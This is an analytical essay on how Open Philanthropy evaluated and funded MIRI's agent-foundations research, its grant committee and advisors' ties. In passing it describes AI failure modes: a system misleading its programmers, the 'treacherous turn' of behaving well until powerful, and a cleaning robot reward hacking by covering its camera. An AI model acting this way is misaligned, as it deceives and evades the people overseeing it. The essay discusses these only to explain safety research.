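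Ideally, the answers would form a full description of a machine that reasons and pursues a goal, ignoring computation time. Dewey thought the result might look like an improved version of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

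MIRI's leaders believed that without significant progress on many of these problems, advanced AI would very probably cause a catastrophe. Dewey had talked to them about this many times and often came away without clear reasons. He and his colleagues also tried to write down more detailed arguments for HRAD, but the results did not persuade them and did not seem to capture MIRI's views either. He fell back on a simpler case, in his own and Karnofsky's phrasing:

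1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once they are capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers don't really know what they are doing and will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
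4. Designers who lack such a description will therefore probably cause a catastrophe. The right way to avoid one is to understand the subject deeply, beginning with that description.

Dewey saw this as an argument for basic science. Maxwell, Einstein and Turing all worked on things that struck them as fundamentally unexplained, and they found important truths that nobody could have predicted. He also accepted much of the case, agreeing that AIXI and other existing theories were unsatisfying, that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about any advanced system unless they have a description of what it is doing that makes them confident it is aligned. He doubted that HRAD would provide that description.

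The people judging the argument had also written it, so it matters whether MIRI recognised it as its own. Soares replied that it was "a decent summary", but he changed the third premise. He thought many mistakes that look small early in the design could make a system extremely difficult to align later. He compared this to a decision in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. That choice still causes security holes.

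Soares did not think the code of an advanced AI had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work. It might also be so obviously misaligned that the developers would know not to use it, but could not fix it in a reasonable time. Dewey found this particularly helpful to know.

They also disagreed about what HRAD was supposed to prevent. After years of conversations and a formal review, Open Philanthropy and MIRI were still working out the main argument for it. As Dewey understood the case for HRAD, its value lay in avoiding problems nobody had thought of yet. Soares put less weight on these and said MIRI often focused on failures that were easy to foresee. This confused Dewey, because Soares's own example, logical uncertainty, was not linked to any particular failure. MIRI replied that it did have specific dangers in mind, such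 as a machine with reasons to mislead its programmers, but expected a better general understanding of reasoning to help with many of them at once.

### Whether complete theories had helped with real systems

Dewey thought HRAD aimed at complete axiomatic descriptions. By this he meant sets of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning, and that researchers choose because the axioms or their consequences are desirable in themselves. He looked for cases in which someone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided the problem, but found none.

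AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the prediction method it uses, are very close to what MIRI hoped to produce, but neither seemed to have been useful in real systems. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work. He thought logical uncertainty might inspire people similarly, but MIRI was claiming much more for its research than that.

Dewey's other doubts were about applying the theory. A real system could only approximate an ideal reasoner, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive, though he said he had gathered no evidence about this. The concepts might also be wrong for understanding real systems. In principle, someone could describe a neural network that predicts its next input as a rough version of Solomonoff induction, but the description might not help anyone understand how the network works or why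 it fails.

Dewey admitted that there might be no precedents because too few people had tried. He thought that attempts to apply such theories were most likely to make him more optimistic, and in the comments he suggested starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo has to estimate which player is winning because it cannot calculate every continuation. The rules already determine who is winning, so AlphaGo is in effect dealing with logical uncertainty. Dewey suggested that MIRI's theory might help people understand how such a program could fail.

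Soares thought AIXI was a poor example because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers were already using, so he wasn't surprised that the combination added little. He preferred to compare HRAD with the work of Claude Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes. Probability theory, for instance, gives machine learning researchers a way to justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way. Dewey said he needed to think more about this before he could respond well.

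Soares's examples make a persuasive case for basic theory in general, but a weaker one for HRAD, because many people have tried to found a new basic theory and few have succeeded as Shannon did. The examples also suggest that Dewey's test was too narrow, since Shannon's theory of information is extremely useful to engineers though it doesn't completely describe any machine.

Another commenter, Kaj, made a similar point about programs in which several processes change the same data at once. Such programs easily go wrong, so computer scientists developed temporal logic, which lets a designer state exactly what should happen, such as "a process that asks for access will eventually get it". The logic doesn't cover the program's speed or interface, but it helps greatly with the part it does cover. HRAD might be useful in the same partial way.

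Much of Dewey's remaining confidence in HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. So far it does not. In the comments on *What just happened?* (2026), his history of the alignment field, Richard Ngo wrote that people had come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano had planned for this possibility, which he called "prosaic" AI, and *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) describes his approach as more or less the standard way of thinking in AI safety. Ngo warned that "prosaic AI" was both a forecast and a research strategy, and that the forecast's success is weaker evidence for the strategy than people assume. Dewey was probably right that HRAD would not apply easily to the first advanced systems, but that doesn't mean the alternative he preferred would make them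 safe.

### Why few AI researchers supported it

Dewey would have expected more AI researchers to strongly advocate HRAD if it were very promising. He reasoned that good basic science usually appeals to at least some people outside the group that produces it, even if their tastes differ. He also thought that if HRAD applied to systems like those of 2017, the people building them should have found it interesting. He did not say how many advocates would change his mind, which would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

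A more charitable explanation was that researchers might have ignored good ideas for social reasons, because MIRI was outside academia and wrote about its work in an unusual way. Dewey thought this explained only part of the lack of interest. In the 2016 review, the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and thoughtfully, and some had been impressed by the HOL paper. He would have expected hasty, dismissive reviews if they had mainly been reacting to MIRI's style. Researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility (building machines that let people correct them), and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, had made value alignment a central theme of his work. MIRI's reputation should have held these ideas back too if it had been the main obstacle.

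Dewey had dealt with the commissioned academics only enough to be moderately confident that they were judging the content. He knew the technical advisors much better and considered them among the best-qualified outsiders in the world to assess MIRI's work, because they understood the alignment problem and were strong researchers by ordinary standards. He called their assessment "probably the single biggest data point" on this question. In practice, then, his criterion depended heavily on the opinions of four people, although he framed it as support from AI researchers in general.

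Dewey then gave a counterexample. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, yet it had won far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected of very promising work. In this case he blamed social dynamics and poor communication, and still thought the work was good.

Dewey's reason was that he knew of a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work and thought well of it, and he had seen no good objections. He gave his own reading only a little weight and would have discarded it if the other evidence had pointed the other way. He saw no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied HRAD closely and come away impressed, so he did not excuse that field's lack of interest.

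This is consistent, but it shows that under Dewey's standard, a profession's indifference mattered when the few people he trusted shared it and could be explained away when they did not. There are good reasons to work like this, since most academics had never looked at MIRI's research. One commenter, who had spent four years in machine learning, said that it wasn't on people's radar. But this approach makes the choice of whom to trust extremely important, and an outsider can't easily check that choice, in part because Dewey did not name the philosophers.

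Decision theory was also one of his four examples of HRAD, so he could consider part of the programme excellent philosophy and still doubt that the programme would make AI safer.

### Learning to reason from humans as the alternative

Comparing HRAD with "learning to reason from humans" lowered Dewey's estimate the most. He based his view of the latter heavily on Christiano's writing but did not claim to speak for Christiano.

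In most machine learning, a system learns whatever internal method gives good results. Dewey wanted people to train the reasoning itself, so that a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that they endorse. The system could also learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people rely on when they aren't sure which theory is correct. A system trained this way might cope with some problems that nobody had foreseen, whereas MIRI's researchers would have to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance.

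Dewey wanted to combine this with caution. A system that can recognise an unfamiliar situation, or tell that it is unsure what people would approve of, can stop and ask. He didn't think either skill was many orders of magnitude harder than what AI could already learn. The system wouldn't need a perfect model of human judgment. Dewey quoted Christiano's argument that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed. A roughly correct system would ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would give them a chance to correct its remaining errors.

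Dewey thought that if something like HRAD did turn out to be necessary, earlier and weaker systems would probably fail in ways that made this clear. He accepted that some failures would give no such warning. One example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough not to have to. A warning also helps only if researchers can develop the missing theory in time, and Soares wrote in his reply that he expected this kind of theory to be particularly hard to put together late in development.

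Dewey called his arguments here "pretty loose" and said little work had been done on the approach. He thought learned rules of reasoning might make it much harder to align a system far more powerful than a person. Parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might even be necessary to make the approach reliable, though he thought this unlikely.

Wei Dai, who had developed some of the ideas behind MIRI's decision theory, objected to the comparison. He worried that Christiano's approach only looked better because it was newer and fewer people had criticised it. From what was online, he estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much discussion. Several people had apparently looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their objections, so each might have found one problem and thought it wasn't so bad, without knowing how many the others had found. Dai considered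 Christiano's approach one of the most promising available, but thought it was much too early to use it as a reason to value MIRI's work less.

Christiano agreed with the basic point, but said in his defence that his proposal was much easier to criticise than MIRI's because he was already writing code. He also thought that many of his proposal's problems would eventually appear in MIRI's programme. Logical inductors, for example, can be unreliable in much the same ways as other learning systems. A commenter called Jacob, probably the advisor Jacob Steinhardt, added that Christiano had written far less than MIRI to justify his approach. Dewey agreed with both of them and said he found the arguments for Christiano's work more solid, even though only Christiano was making them.

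Dai was not satisfied, and gave an example of a problem that could complicate the simple argument. If the human overseer disapproves of some powerful but dangerous technique, a rival whose AI uses it anyway may have the stronger system. Anyone who still thinks the approach is promising then has to explain how the safe system will keep up, and that explanation may be as subtle as anything MIRI had offered. Dai suspected that MIRI's case was harder to follow partly because it had already been through many such exchanges. He had also noticed that Christiano had added notes to an old post, which Dai took to mean that Christiano now saw his own approach as harder than he had first thought.

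Dewey was relying mainly on Christiano's arguments, but Christiano himself was not especially confident in his approach. Bensinger quoted an earlier comment in which Christiano put the chance that his overall approach could work at "something like 50-50" and described MIRI's position as "obviously not". Dewey's 75% does not conflict with Christiano's figure, because it was about a different claim and a wider set of methods.

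Someone else in the discussion suggested that Christiano's approach might have a hidden weakness because it was so close to ordinary machine learning. If most of the people assessing it shared the same assumptions, they could all miss the same flaw. Dai then found that all four people who had advised Open Philanthropy on the 2016 grant either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. One participant replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had initially pursued MIRI's approach. Dai answered with a list of people, including Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski, who had posted on MIRI's research forum but were not employed there at the time of the grant. Open Philanthropy could have asked some of them for at least a second opinion.

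A commenter called Tobias thought the comparison depended on how quickly AI would advance. Gradual progress would let developers test systems and fix their mistakes, but very sudden progress might leave them only one attempt, which would favour the more principled approach. Dewey was not ready to accept that HRAD was more principled. In his view, the real difference was how much of a machine's behaviour people specify by hand and how much the machine learns, and he worried that trying to solve everything formally beforehand would be riskier.

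### How 25% became 10%

| Dewey's estimate | What it is the probability of | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, with a question mark | HRAD will be applicable to advanced AI | No condition stated |
| About 20% | HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI around the time any advanced AI becomes possible | HRAD becomes mature, and relatively little other alignment research takes place |
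| 75%, with a question mark | Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising than HRAD | No condition stated |
| About 10% | HRAD would be very helpful | HRAD becomes mature, and other alignment research goes ahead in reasonable amounts |

Dewey's 20% figure combines his doubts about applicability with the lack of support from AI researchers. He halved it to 10% when he compared agent foundations with other research. He considered 10% the figure that mattered for decisions, because other people were in fact going to do other alignment research.

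Dewey did not show a calculation for the 10%, which is best read as an overall judgment. If there were a 75% chance that other research would make HRAD unnecessary, whether or not HRAD worked, the 20% would fall to 5%, not 10%. But one approach can be more promising than another without making the other useless. HRAD is also most likely to apply if advanced AI looks unlike today's systems, and in that case learning from humans might work less well.

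Dewey's estimate of how much HRAD would help assumed that it would reach a high level of maturity, and he gave no probability of that happening. If MIRI had an even chance of getting that far in time, the overall chance of a large benefit would be about 5%.

MIRI's confidence in its views raised Dewey's estimate. He had been talking with its researchers for five years and thought they were thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about the dangers of AI. He thought it would be wrong to give their views only a very small chance, such as 1%, of being closer to the truth than his. The people whose work he was judging therefore influenced his estimate, as did the advisors and Christiano.

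### Why a 10% chance justified some funding

Open Philanthropy was willing to fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail, so a 10% chance of success was not in itself an obstacle. Dewey asked how HRAD compared with other uses of the money and of his time.

Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants to come from building the field, by increasing the number of people with deep knowledge of both machine learning and its risks. HRAD seemed much less useful for this because few AI researchers were interested in it, so a grant would attract fewer people to the field. Their lack of interest also made him less confident that the research would work.

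In HRAD's favor, other researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect it than other alignment work, so Open Philanthropy's support could make a large difference if HRAD turned out to be important. HRAD was also easy to fund because MIRI could expand as soon as it had more money, while other technical safety grants usually took a lot of staff time as well.

Dewey was "excited to support at least some HRAD work", but he preferred to fund other research. He wanted enough HRAD work to continue that people could learn whether it could apply to advanced AI, and that other researchers could come across it and perhaps become advocates. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for this, and he was ambivalent about recommending money to expand it.

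One commenter asked why Good Ventures did not pursue every decent opportunity in AI safety, given how much money it had and how scarce good opportunities were. Another, Eli, doubted that Dewey's sense of the right size for MIRI depended much on its actual size, and suggested imagining MIRI at half or twice that size and checking whether that also felt about right. Eli thought that if a line of research had a 10% chance of being decisive for human survival, as many people as possible should be working on it. A 10% chance of being decisive is a stronger claim than Dewey's, since research can help significantly without being decisive. The post does not explain how to get from a 10% probability to a number of researchers or a sum of money.

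## The outside review and the committee behind MIRI's larger grants, 2017 to 2020

After the $500,000 grant of August 2016, Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in more depth two years later. Before renewing its support, it would probably want a stronger and easier-to-judge case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive machine learning results, or another kind of new positive impact. Any one of these might have been enough, but it also wrote, more strictly, that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

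Open Philanthropy kept supporting MIRI, on a much larger scale. Between October 2017 and the end of 2020, it recommended another $14.1 million in general support, which MIRI could spend on any of its work.

| Grant | Amount | Period | Who set the amount | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky | A long page and nine written assessments |
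| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Open Philanthropy, from MIRI's budget estimate | Two reasons, one of them in some detail |
| February 2019, increased that November | $2,652,500 | Two years | A committee | One sentence |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The same committee | Almost the same sentence |

### A very positive review of logical induction

Open Philanthropy increased its support after 14 months, sooner than it had expected. In October 2017 it recommended $1.25 million a year for three years, more in total than the two-year, $3 million grant it had rejected in 2016.

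The main reason was a new and very positive review of logical induction, the one result that no outsider had assessed in 2016. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, a machine learning researcher, but said that this person was interested in AI safety, was rated an outstanding researcher by at least one of its close advisors, and was generally regarded as outstanding in machine learning. It had not previously found anyone who met these criteria as well and was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

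The technical advisors had not been persuaded, and Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of their opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research. It now saw a much more robust case, but only for the weaker claim that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other safety research. Dewey's 10% estimate from a few months earlier arguably already supported that claim. Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally give a lab this much on the basis of one such review. It did so for MIRI because the review strengthened the original case for the 2016 grant, especially the points about MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, distinctive perspective, history in the area and shared values with Open Philanthropy.

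The other reason concerned how outsiders would interpret the grant, and did not depend on MIRI having produced anything new. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had worried that a large sum would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended, particularly because it had not yet made many grants in the area. By late 2017 it had made several more, so one large grant would stand out less.

The review helped to decide whether MIRI would get a large grant, but the amount, $1.25 million a year, depended largely on MIRI's spending plans. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the figure was half of MIRI's own conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's budget, because it did not want the organisation to depend too heavily on one funder. It also made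 the increase conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

### What one enthusiastic expert can show

It was reasonable to look for a reviewer interested in AI safety, who might be able to judge the work's purpose as well as its mathematics. But such a reviewer is more likely to know MIRI's researchers or to have already accepted some of their ideas. Still, the four technical advisors were also interested in AI safety and were mostly unimpressed by MIRI, so the interest alone doesn't explain the reviewer's praise. Dai had pointed out that the advisors leaned towards machine learning. The reviewer came from that field, which also counts in MIRI's favour because the praise is harder to explain as a shared taste for MIRI's kind of theory.

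The number of people Open Philanthropy had asked matters more. In an invented example, a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that some research is extremely valuable. A good reviewer will be very positive half the time if it is, and a fifth of the time if it isn't. If the funder asks one reviewer, who is very positive, the chance that the research is extremely valuable rises to about 22%. But if the funder asks five reviewers independently and only one is very positive, the chance falls to about 4%, even if that review is word for word the same as the single reviewer's.

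Open Philanthropy did not report how many researchers had assessed logical induction by October 2017, so readers cannot tell whether the 2017 reviewer was the only outsider it consulted or the most favourable of several. Most of the lukewarm reviewers of 2016 had read only other papers, so their reviews cannot be counted against the 2017 one.

The review also did not clearly settle whether MIRI's research was relevant to making AI safer. Open Philanthropy introduced it as help with evaluating the technical quality of MIRI's work, which it had previously found difficult. A brilliant theorem about logical uncertainty would show that MIRI could do good mathematics, but Dewey's main doubt was whether anyone could apply such theorems to real machines. The reviewer may have discussed this too, but Open Philanthropy did not report any such argument, though it had said it wanted a new argument for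 relevance.

A hits-based funder could reasonably care that even one such person existed, and one outstanding advocate partly answers Dewey's concern about the lack of support from AI researchers. But the technical advisors still had some control over who could count as an advocate, since a reviewer needed a high rating from at least one of them. Open Philanthropy also published only its own description of the review that helped MIRI most, so readers can't judge whether the praise was deserved, as they can with the 2016 reviews of the HOL paper.

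### A committee that averaged its members' votes

Open Philanthropy changed how it set the size of the next two grants. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, a page last updated in September 2019, describes the new process as an experiment for several of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy no longer wanted a single program officer to recommend each amount, so a small committee of staff and trusted outside advisors read material from the organisations and met to discuss them, including how much more money each could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of reserving some for later. The average of these proposals determined the grants.

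Here is an invented example with three members and a budget of $9 million:

| | Theory institute | Training charity | Research group | Saved for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | $6 million | $2 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Member B | $0 | $5 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Member C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Average (the grant) | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million | $1 million |

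In a yes-or-no vote, the members would reject funding the theory institute two to one. Under the committee's averaging rule, it gets $2 million, entirely because of Member A. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgment.

This is compatible with Karnofsky's objection to government funders, because they average reviewers' scores, while the committee averages how its members would divide the money. If a funder only pays for applications that score above some cut-off, one very high score among several low ones usually isn't enough to get an application funded. On the committee, any money an enthusiast assigns to a project adds to its grant, so the committee can make unusual grants, though they will be smaller than the enthusiast wanted.

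One drawback of the rule is that no member can propose less than $0, so someone who thinks an institute is harmful has no more influence on its grant than someone who merely prefers the alternatives. Members can also gain by exaggerating. If Member A wanted the institute to get $3 million and knew that the others would give it nothing, A's best vote would be the full $9 million. Whether anyone on the real committee voted this way is unknown. Discussion beforehand might discourage exaggeration, but it would also let members guess how the others would vote.

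The biggest problem for anyone trying to find out whose judgment mattered is that the average doesn't show the individual votes. The institute would also get $2 million if all three members thought that was the right amount, and from outside that grant would look identical to one that reflected a single member's conviction.

### The grants of 2019 and 2020

The committee's first grant to MIRI came in February 2019 and supplemented the three-year grant from 2017. MIRI planned to spend the money on alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy increased the award to $2,652,500. MIRI later put the second half of the 2019 grant at about $1.06 million, which suggests the original award was about $2.1 million and the increase about $500,000.

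The 2020 grant was nearly three times as large. MIRI calculated that this grant and the rest of the 2019 money would provide $4.38 million a year for two years, or about 60% of what MIRI expected to spend. That exceeded the 50% target Open Philanthropy had set in 2017. About $1.46 million was supposed to come from a new partner, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Open Philanthropy then decided against the partnership, and other funders covered his share.

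Both times, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that it had based the amount on the committee's combined judgments. It gave no other reasons for the $7.7 million and did not mention any paper, theorem or reviewer. It used the same sentence for two grants totalling $7.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community, and for one to the AI research organisation Ought, so readers can learn very little from it about MIRI in particular.

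The annual payments had risen a great deal, even though the earlier write-ups had been sceptical about the research. Several things could explain this. MIRI's annual spending had grown from about $2 million to more than $5 million, and the committee considered how much more money each organisation could use. The fixed budget may also have grown. Some members may have thought more highly of MIRI than the advisors did in 2016. Outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most without seeing the votes.

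Open Philanthropy did not name the members on its page about the committee, and there seems to be no other public list. It described the outside advisors as "knowledgeable about the relevant organizations", which is a different qualification from being able to judge a proof about logical uncertainty. The same people had to compare MIRI with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which does not do that kind of research. Carl Shulman advised Open Philanthropy around this time, according to its *Centre for Effective Altruism* grant page from March 2018, but it had many advisors, and this is no evidence that he sat on the committee. Because the members are anonymous, readers can't check whether any of them had worked with MIRI or had studied agent foundations closely.

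Open Philanthropy had found it hard to understand each organisation well enough to provide what it considered sufficient oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. It admitted that its accountability, oversight and vetting fell short of its ideal. It also thought that individual donors sometimes believed it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. The committee was meant to help by making decisions less idiosyncratic and giving each organisation more people to answer to.

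The 2016 review is by far the best-documented judgment of MIRI's research, but the grant that followed it was only about 3% of the general support that Open Philanthropy recommended for MIRI from 2016 to 2020. The committee set the amounts of grants that made up about 71% of that support.

The committee ended in February 2022, when two of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking teams took over its work. One of them appears to be Claire Zabel's team, which still had an earlier name when she described it that year in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*. Her team was spending less time evaluating organisations and more time creating new opportunities for funding. She argued that a funder usually learns much less from the fifth evaluation of a grantee than from the first. That might also explain why the committee's grants came with so little new reasoning, although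 MIRI's case was unusual because the first evaluation had left the main question open.

### How far MIRI met the 2016 conditions

The favourable review of logical induction is the best evidence that MIRI had met one of the conditions. Open Philanthropy said the review made the case for a nontrivial chance of great value much more robust, which is at least close to the stronger case it had asked for. It is less clear that the case had become easier to judge, because Open Philanthropy still relied on one expert's opinion of a highly technical result, its own advisors still disagreed on balance, and nobody else could read the review.

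None of the three later grant pages mentions results from the machine learning programme, and Open Philanthropy did not point to any other kind of new benefit. It had paid for a project that might have produced one. In June 2018 Good Ventures gave MIRI a separate $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people leave their jobs and retrain for AI safety. But Open Philanthropy did not cite that project's results when it explained the 2019 and 2020 grants.

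Strictly speaking, Open Philanthropy did not break its own rules. It had written that it would "likely" need to see one of these things before renewing its support after two years. The 2017 grant came before the two years were up and lasted until about 2020, so no renewal was due in August 2018. When the committee added money in 2019, Open Philanthropy could argue that the 2017 review had already supplied the stronger case. But it had also expected to reassess MIRI in more depth, and its explanations of the two committee grants do not report that it did.

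In December 2020, according to a later EA Forum post, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The committee had already set the $7.7 million grant by then, and one failure doesn't prove that a funder who accepts a 90% chance of failure made a bad decision. Still, the committee made its largest award to MIRI in the same year that MIRI's leaders lost confidence in much of the work.

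### MIRI's funding after 2020

There is no sign that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more general support after 2020. An EA Forum entry on MIRI put the total from Open Philanthropy at over $14.7 million as of July 2022, which matches the four general grants plus the retraining grant. In November 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $50,000 that passed through MIRI to AI Impacts, a group working on strategic questions about AI. A comment in *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* on the EA Forum noted that Coefficient Giving now lists only selected grants, so a missing later entry does not prove that it gave MIRI nothing.

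MIRI had little need to ask. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced about $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, which MIRI could spend in instalments until 2025, and $4.4 million from Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. MIRI also began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2024), and from 2023 it turned to public awareness and governance because it thought alignment research was going far too slowly to prevent disaster. It held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, it supported only a small amount of technical alignment research of its own (MIRI, 2025).

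Moskovitz's money reached MIRI again in early 2026, when he donated $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The donation was larger than any single grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended to MIRI. MIRI thanked him by name and did not mention Coefficient Giving, so Coefficient Giving's program officers may have had no part in the decision. MIRI now mainly warns the public and policymakers about superintelligence, and supporting that work did not require anyone to judge a theory of ideal reasoning.

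## Advisors whose own research was funded

Open Philanthropy kept its committee members anonymous, but it had named the four technical advisors who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt were all active researchers with their own views about which safety research was worth doing. Within a year of the MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy recommended funding for the laboratory where two of them worked and for the professor supervising a third.

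Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published when each advisor started or stopped. Amodei and Steinhardt appear earliest in its records. They went with Karnofsky to a meeting about MIRI's strategy in 2013, and Open Philanthropy later described both as science advisors. All four were technical advisors by June 2016, and Amodei and Christiano still were in March 2017.

### The agenda the four advisors wrote together

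In June 2016, about two months before the MIRI grant, the advisors and two other researchers published a list of problems they wanted more people to study. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five practical problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers of a machine learning system did not intend. A cleaning robot can illustrate all five:

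- **Side effects:** The robot should not knock over a vase because its instructions mentioned only the dirt.
- **Reward hacking:** A robot that earns rewards for seeing no mess might cover its own camera.
- **Limited supervision:** People cannot check everything the robot does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** The robot can experiment with ways of mopping, but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
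- **Unfamiliar conditions:** A robot that learned to clean offices should notice that a factory is different and take more care.

Researchers could start experimenting on these problems immediately. To study limited supervision, they can give a program its score in only a few of the games it plays and measure how well it does in all of them. If it plays almost as well as a program that always gets its score, the method works, at least for games. Researchers working on agent foundations had no equivalent test.

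Both agendas were about machines that do things their designers never wanted. MIRI's researchers started with how an ideal agent should reason, while Amodei and colleagues started with the machine learning of 2016 and asked how it could go wrong. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion of AI safety risks "very hypothetical and speculative" and thought it essential to ground the concerns in real machine learning research. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) welcomed the empirical focus of Amodei and colleagues' paper and considered its problems also relevant to long-term safety.

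Open Philanthropy publicly endorsed the agenda. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) called the four advisors "friends" and recommended their paper to anyone who wanted to know what sort of research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. Open Philanthropy was still considering MIRI's work at the time, and the reviewers of that work had just publicly committed themselves to a different approach.

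Karnofsky objected to relying on a complex theory without testing it in 2012, before any of these four are known to have advised him. They may have strengthened his preference for experiments, or he may have found their advice convincing because he already had that preference.

### Amodei, Christiano and the $30 million for OpenAI

Amodei had recently moved from Google Brain to OpenAI when the Future of Life Institute (2016) interviewed him in August 2016. Christiano was also working there by March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. That was 20 times as much per year as MIRI had received.

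Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that both men were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky would also join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. The previous year, he had written that he and Tuna signed off on every grant. Open Philanthropy did not report that he had stepped aside from this decision or that it had asked someone without such ties to review it.

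The advisors influenced the grant. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with an organisation outside academia and government that was trying to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and was advancing the field. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, and based this "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It did not say which advisors it asked, so Amodei and Christiano may have been recommending their own employer, or Open Philanthropy may have relied on the other advisors for this question.

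Their advice does not explain why Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI over DeepMind. Open Philanthropy said it shared values with OpenAI, that their starting assumptions differed in useful ways, and that both were in San Francisco. It also expected informal relationships between the two staffs to help them communicate. A stricter funder might have seen those relationships as a reason for caution, but Open Philanthropy counted them in favour of the grant.

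The advisors had already influenced Open Philanthropy's view of where safety research should happen. In explaining the 2016 MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy guessed that safety researchers would have more impact at places such as top AI labs than at MIRI, mainly because it and its advisors had an intuition that safety work should stay close to the most advanced AI research. Olah worked at Google Brain and Amodei at OpenAI, so this intuition favoured their employers, though they may also have chosen to work there because of it.

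The OpenAI grant was still not a judgment on a theory of alignment. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and thought working closely with OpenAI would probably achieve more than supporting any particular line of research. OpenAI could spend the money on anything. The grant helped fund the organization where Christiano was developing his ideas about learning from human approval, but Open Philanthropy did not give those ideas as a reason for it.

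The connections became closer during the grant. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married, she and her brother became vice presidents at OpenAI, and Olah moved there in 2018. In 2021 the Amodeis and Olah helped found Anthropic, an AI company, and Moskovitz was an early investor. His investment was not an Open Philanthropy grant, and no public evidence connects it to the advisors' earlier role.

### What Open Philanthropy stopped publishing in 2017

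The OpenAI disclosure is one of the few still on Open Philanthropy's website. The organisation's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that it generally stopped publishing such information in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures. It thought some of them had unnecessarily infringed on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that readers needed to understand a grant.

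Someone using the name riceissa compiled the disclosures that same month (riceissa, 2017). Six of the 11 listed grants for reducing AI risk had a disclosure, compared with four of the 46 for animal welfare. The list is unofficial and incomplete, but the difference is large. It fits Open Philanthropy's claim that people in some fields tend to know one another, and it means that any rule about personal ties would have affected the organization's AI grants unusually often.

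riceissa listed 68 ties and classified 37 as professional, 10 as friendships, four as romantic relationships and one as a marriage. Christiano appeared four times on the funder's side and five on the grantee's.

Open Philanthropy accepted such ties because a ban would have forced it to give up some of its best opportunities. It still relied on officers to disclose relationships, even ones of doubtful relevance, to the people who approved the grant. Disclosure protects a decision only if the approvers are more detached than the officer. Karnofsky, who was normally one of the approvers, had the closest ties of anyone in the OpenAI case.

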